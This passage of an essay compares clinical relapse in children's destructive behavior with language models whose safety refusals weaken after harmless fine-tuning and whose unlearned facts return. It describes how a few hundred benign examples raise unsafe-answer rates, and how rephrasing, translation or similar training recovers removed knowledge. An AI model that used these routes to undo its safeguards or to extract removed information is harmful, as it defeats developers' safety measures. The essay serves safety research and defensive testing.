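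In *On the scope and characteristics of relapse when treating severe destructive behavior*, Mitteer, Greer and colleagues (2022) examined 25 treatments and found resurgence in 76% and renewal in 69%. Relapse was no less likely at later changes than at earlier ones, so children did not seem to get used to the disruptions.

Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues tested what happens when two causes of relapse coincide. Eighty students shot down planes by clicking one key, and then only a second key worked. The final test came either immediately or 48 hours later, with the second key either still working or not. Students went back to clicking the first key after the delay, and also when the second key stopped working. They clicked it most when both happened, at 19.7 clicks a minute. The rates for the two groups that experienced only one of these changes sum to 21.6, and the researchers conclude that the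 effects add up. However, the test lasted only 16 seconds, and summing the two rates counts any leftover clicking twice. Still, the result suggests that the first day after a holiday is a bad time for a caregiver to start ignoring a child's requests.

### Four ways to reduce resurgence

*Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compared strategies based on a theory that likens a well-reinforced behavior to a heavy moving object. Each child received treatment both with and without one of the strategies, in rooms of different colors. The therapists then stopped all reinforcement, and 21 of the 24 children showed enough resurgence to analyze.

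| Strategy | Less resurgence, as a share of the pre-treatment rate | Less resurgence, in responses per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce destructive behavior less often before treatment | 6 of 6 children | 3 of 6 |
| Reinforce requests less often during treatment | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Give three times as many treatment sessions | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All three together | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The first column makes two of the strategies look better than they are. If a child hits more often before treatment, the same amount of hitting afterwards counts as a smaller relapse. One boy, Owen, did better with the strategy by this measure, but he averaged 11 destructive responses a minute with it and 9.8 without it.

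Four of six children did better with longer treatment, which would happen about a third of the time if treatment length made no difference. A follow-up with a wider range of durations found no consistent benefit, and neither did another laboratory's review of 40 cases. The researchers therefore advise against prolonging treatment just to prevent resurgence.

### Safety training and later harmless training

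Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests they would otherwise often answer. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that further demonstration training can weaken these refusals even when the new examples are harmless. After one pass through a standard set of everyday instructions and answers, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

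Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a larger effect after training on only 100 harmless examples. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 7.3% to 63.6%. The training was harsh enough to lower Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, Llama's rate of unsafe answers was 2.4% after 100 examples and its knowledge score barely changed, but the unsafe rate reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews similar results and concludes that the damage is too common and too dependent on the task to be random drift.

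Of the three kinds of relapse, this most resembles resurgence. The model has learned to refuse in place of an old behavior, and the old behavior returns when training no longer supports refusing. But if a developer simply stops training on refusals, the model goes on refusing. Other training has to change the weights, and in this case every new example shows a model doing as the user asks. Because the same weights handle harmful requests, the model probably becomes somewhat more likely to comply with those too.

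Reward training doesn't produce resurgence in the animal trainer's sense either, because withdrawing reward from the replacement behavior changes nothing by itself. Penalizing the replacement could bring back the old behavior, but mainly if earlier training left the old behavior as the second most likely.

Reward training may also weaken refusals less than demonstrations do. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that training on problems with checkable answers improved models' reasoning while preserving or even strengthening their safety behavior. Its theoretical argument depends on a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and some developers leave that penalty out.

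The refusals that disappear can be recovered too. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back down to zero after training on the 100 harmless examples. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut one Llama model's unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing its weights. Guo and colleagues infer that the model still recognizes harmful requests and has only lost the link between recognizing them and refusing them. That is plausible, but ten examples might be enough to teach refusal to a model that never had safety training, and Guo and colleagues don't report that comparison.

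### Removed knowledge that returns

Unlearning is an attempt to make a model forget particular material, such as private data or dangerous information, without retraining it from the beginning. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used several methods to remove facts about invented authors from small Llama models, then briefly trained the models on material they were supposed to keep. With one method, this training raised the model's score for reproducing the removed text from 0.105 to 0.412. The score stayed at about 0.06 for a model that had never seen that text, so the first model was recovering the facts, not guessing them.

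Chen and colleagues explain why some removals last longer. The update to a weight is proportional to the activity of its input, so training on other material can't directly change a weight whose input is active only for the removed facts. Their method sets such weights to zero. The score then rose only from 0.099 to 0.133, but the model's general usefulness fell to 0.49, compared with 0.60 for the model that had never seen the facts.

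Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that training on sentences with a similar form brings back forgotten facts more than training on the same subject does. They made a model forget ten invented authors, then trained it either on other questions about those authors or on questions about different authors worded like the forgotten questions. The similarly worded questions consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. In one case they restored names after a few updates, while questions about the same authors restored none.

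This relearning is more like a pigeon resuming an old habit after a few pellets than like any of the three kinds of relapse, because the model does receive new training. Renewal is a closer comparison when the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which rephrasing a question, or translating it into another language, brought out supposedly forgotten information. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) notes that related text in the conversation can also be enough. The model had learned not to give the information in response to certain inputs, much as inoculated models did not show a trait until an instruction like the one used in training reappeared.

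### Do models drift back on their own?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text. They call this elasticity and compare a model to two springs joined end to end, one for the pretraining data and one for the safety data. The larger dataset has the stiffer spring, so a pull stretches it less. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the safety data, further training should disturb the model's fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The proof assumes the model trained on all the data together, but real models train in stages.

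In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models trained on more of the desired examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were nearing their pretraining behavior. Larger models and those with more pretraining also declined faster at first. Because the later examples directly opposed the earlier ones, the experiment shows how quickly a model learns the reverse of its safety training, but not that it returns to its old behavior whatever it learns next.

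Another experiment compared training a model on answers from a later saved version of itself with training it on answers from an earlier one. Training on the earlier version's answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. But the texts differed, and the earlier version's answers may just have been easier to predict.

This return to pretrained behavior is the closest parallel in models to spontaneous recovery, since in both cases older learning regains influence over behavior at the expense of newer learning. But a model's weights don't change with time alone, so a month's break can't bring back a suppressed behavior in a model as it can in a rat. If a deployed model's refusals weaken while its weights stay fixed, the cause must be in its inputs or the software around it.

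### Clinical remedies tried on models

Longer treatment has had mixed results on models as well. Guo and colleagues gave models either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples before the harmless training. The larger number reduced unsafe answers by 5 to 26 percentage points across two models and two sets of harmless examples, but at least 59% of answers were still unsafe. Ji and colleagues found that safe behavior declined faster after more safety training, though only when the later training used opposing examples.

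Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety material first appeared in a small model's pretraining. After later training on mathematics, models given the material from 20% of the way through were generally the safest under ordinary sampling, even though models given it from the start were trained on more of it. With a decoding method that steers away from text the model itself flags as harmful, introducing the material from the start worked best.

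Nobody seems to have tested gradual thinning on a model. The closest tested method keeps some safety examples in the later training, which is more like continuing to reinforce a child's requests. When the 2023 study mixed 250 to 1,000 of them into the harmless data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to about 20 to 22%, still well above the original 5.5%. Adding more examples within that range did not steadily reduce the rate. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as ordinary forgetting and adapts methods designed to preserve old skills while a model learns new ones. A test of thinning would start the later training with many safety examples, reduce them in steps, and compare the result with training that spreads the same total evenly.

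Training in several settings is the best-supported way to reduce relapse. Yoon and colleagues reworded the questions a model was meant to forget in many ways, then used these versions for unlearning. The model forgot faster, kept more of its general ability, and recovered less of what it had forgotten when it was later trained on harmless material. This resembles extinguishing a behavior in several rooms, which Bernal-Gamboa and coworkers had found to reduce relapse in people.

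Renewal therefore has a real counterpart in models, although the evidence for the remedy comes mostly from small models and invented facts. Resurgence has a partial counterpart. Continuing to support the replacement behavior helps both children and models, but in models the old behavior returns because of new training, not because a reward has stopped. Spontaneous recovery resembles what happens in models only superficially.

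Developers should pay more attention to relapse than to bursts. The clinical percentages exaggerate the difference between the two, because resurgence is defined much more loosely than a burst. The behavior returned to its average pre-treatment rate or higher in only 6 of the 25 treatments (24%), the same share in which Lerman and Iwata found bursts. The case is much stronger for models, because withdrawing reward produces no burst across training, while several teams have measured suppressed behavior returning after training that was not meant to affect it. A developer who adapts a model should repeat the original safety tests after every later round of training, even training on harmless material such as school mathematics, and should include questions worded differently from those used in the safety training.
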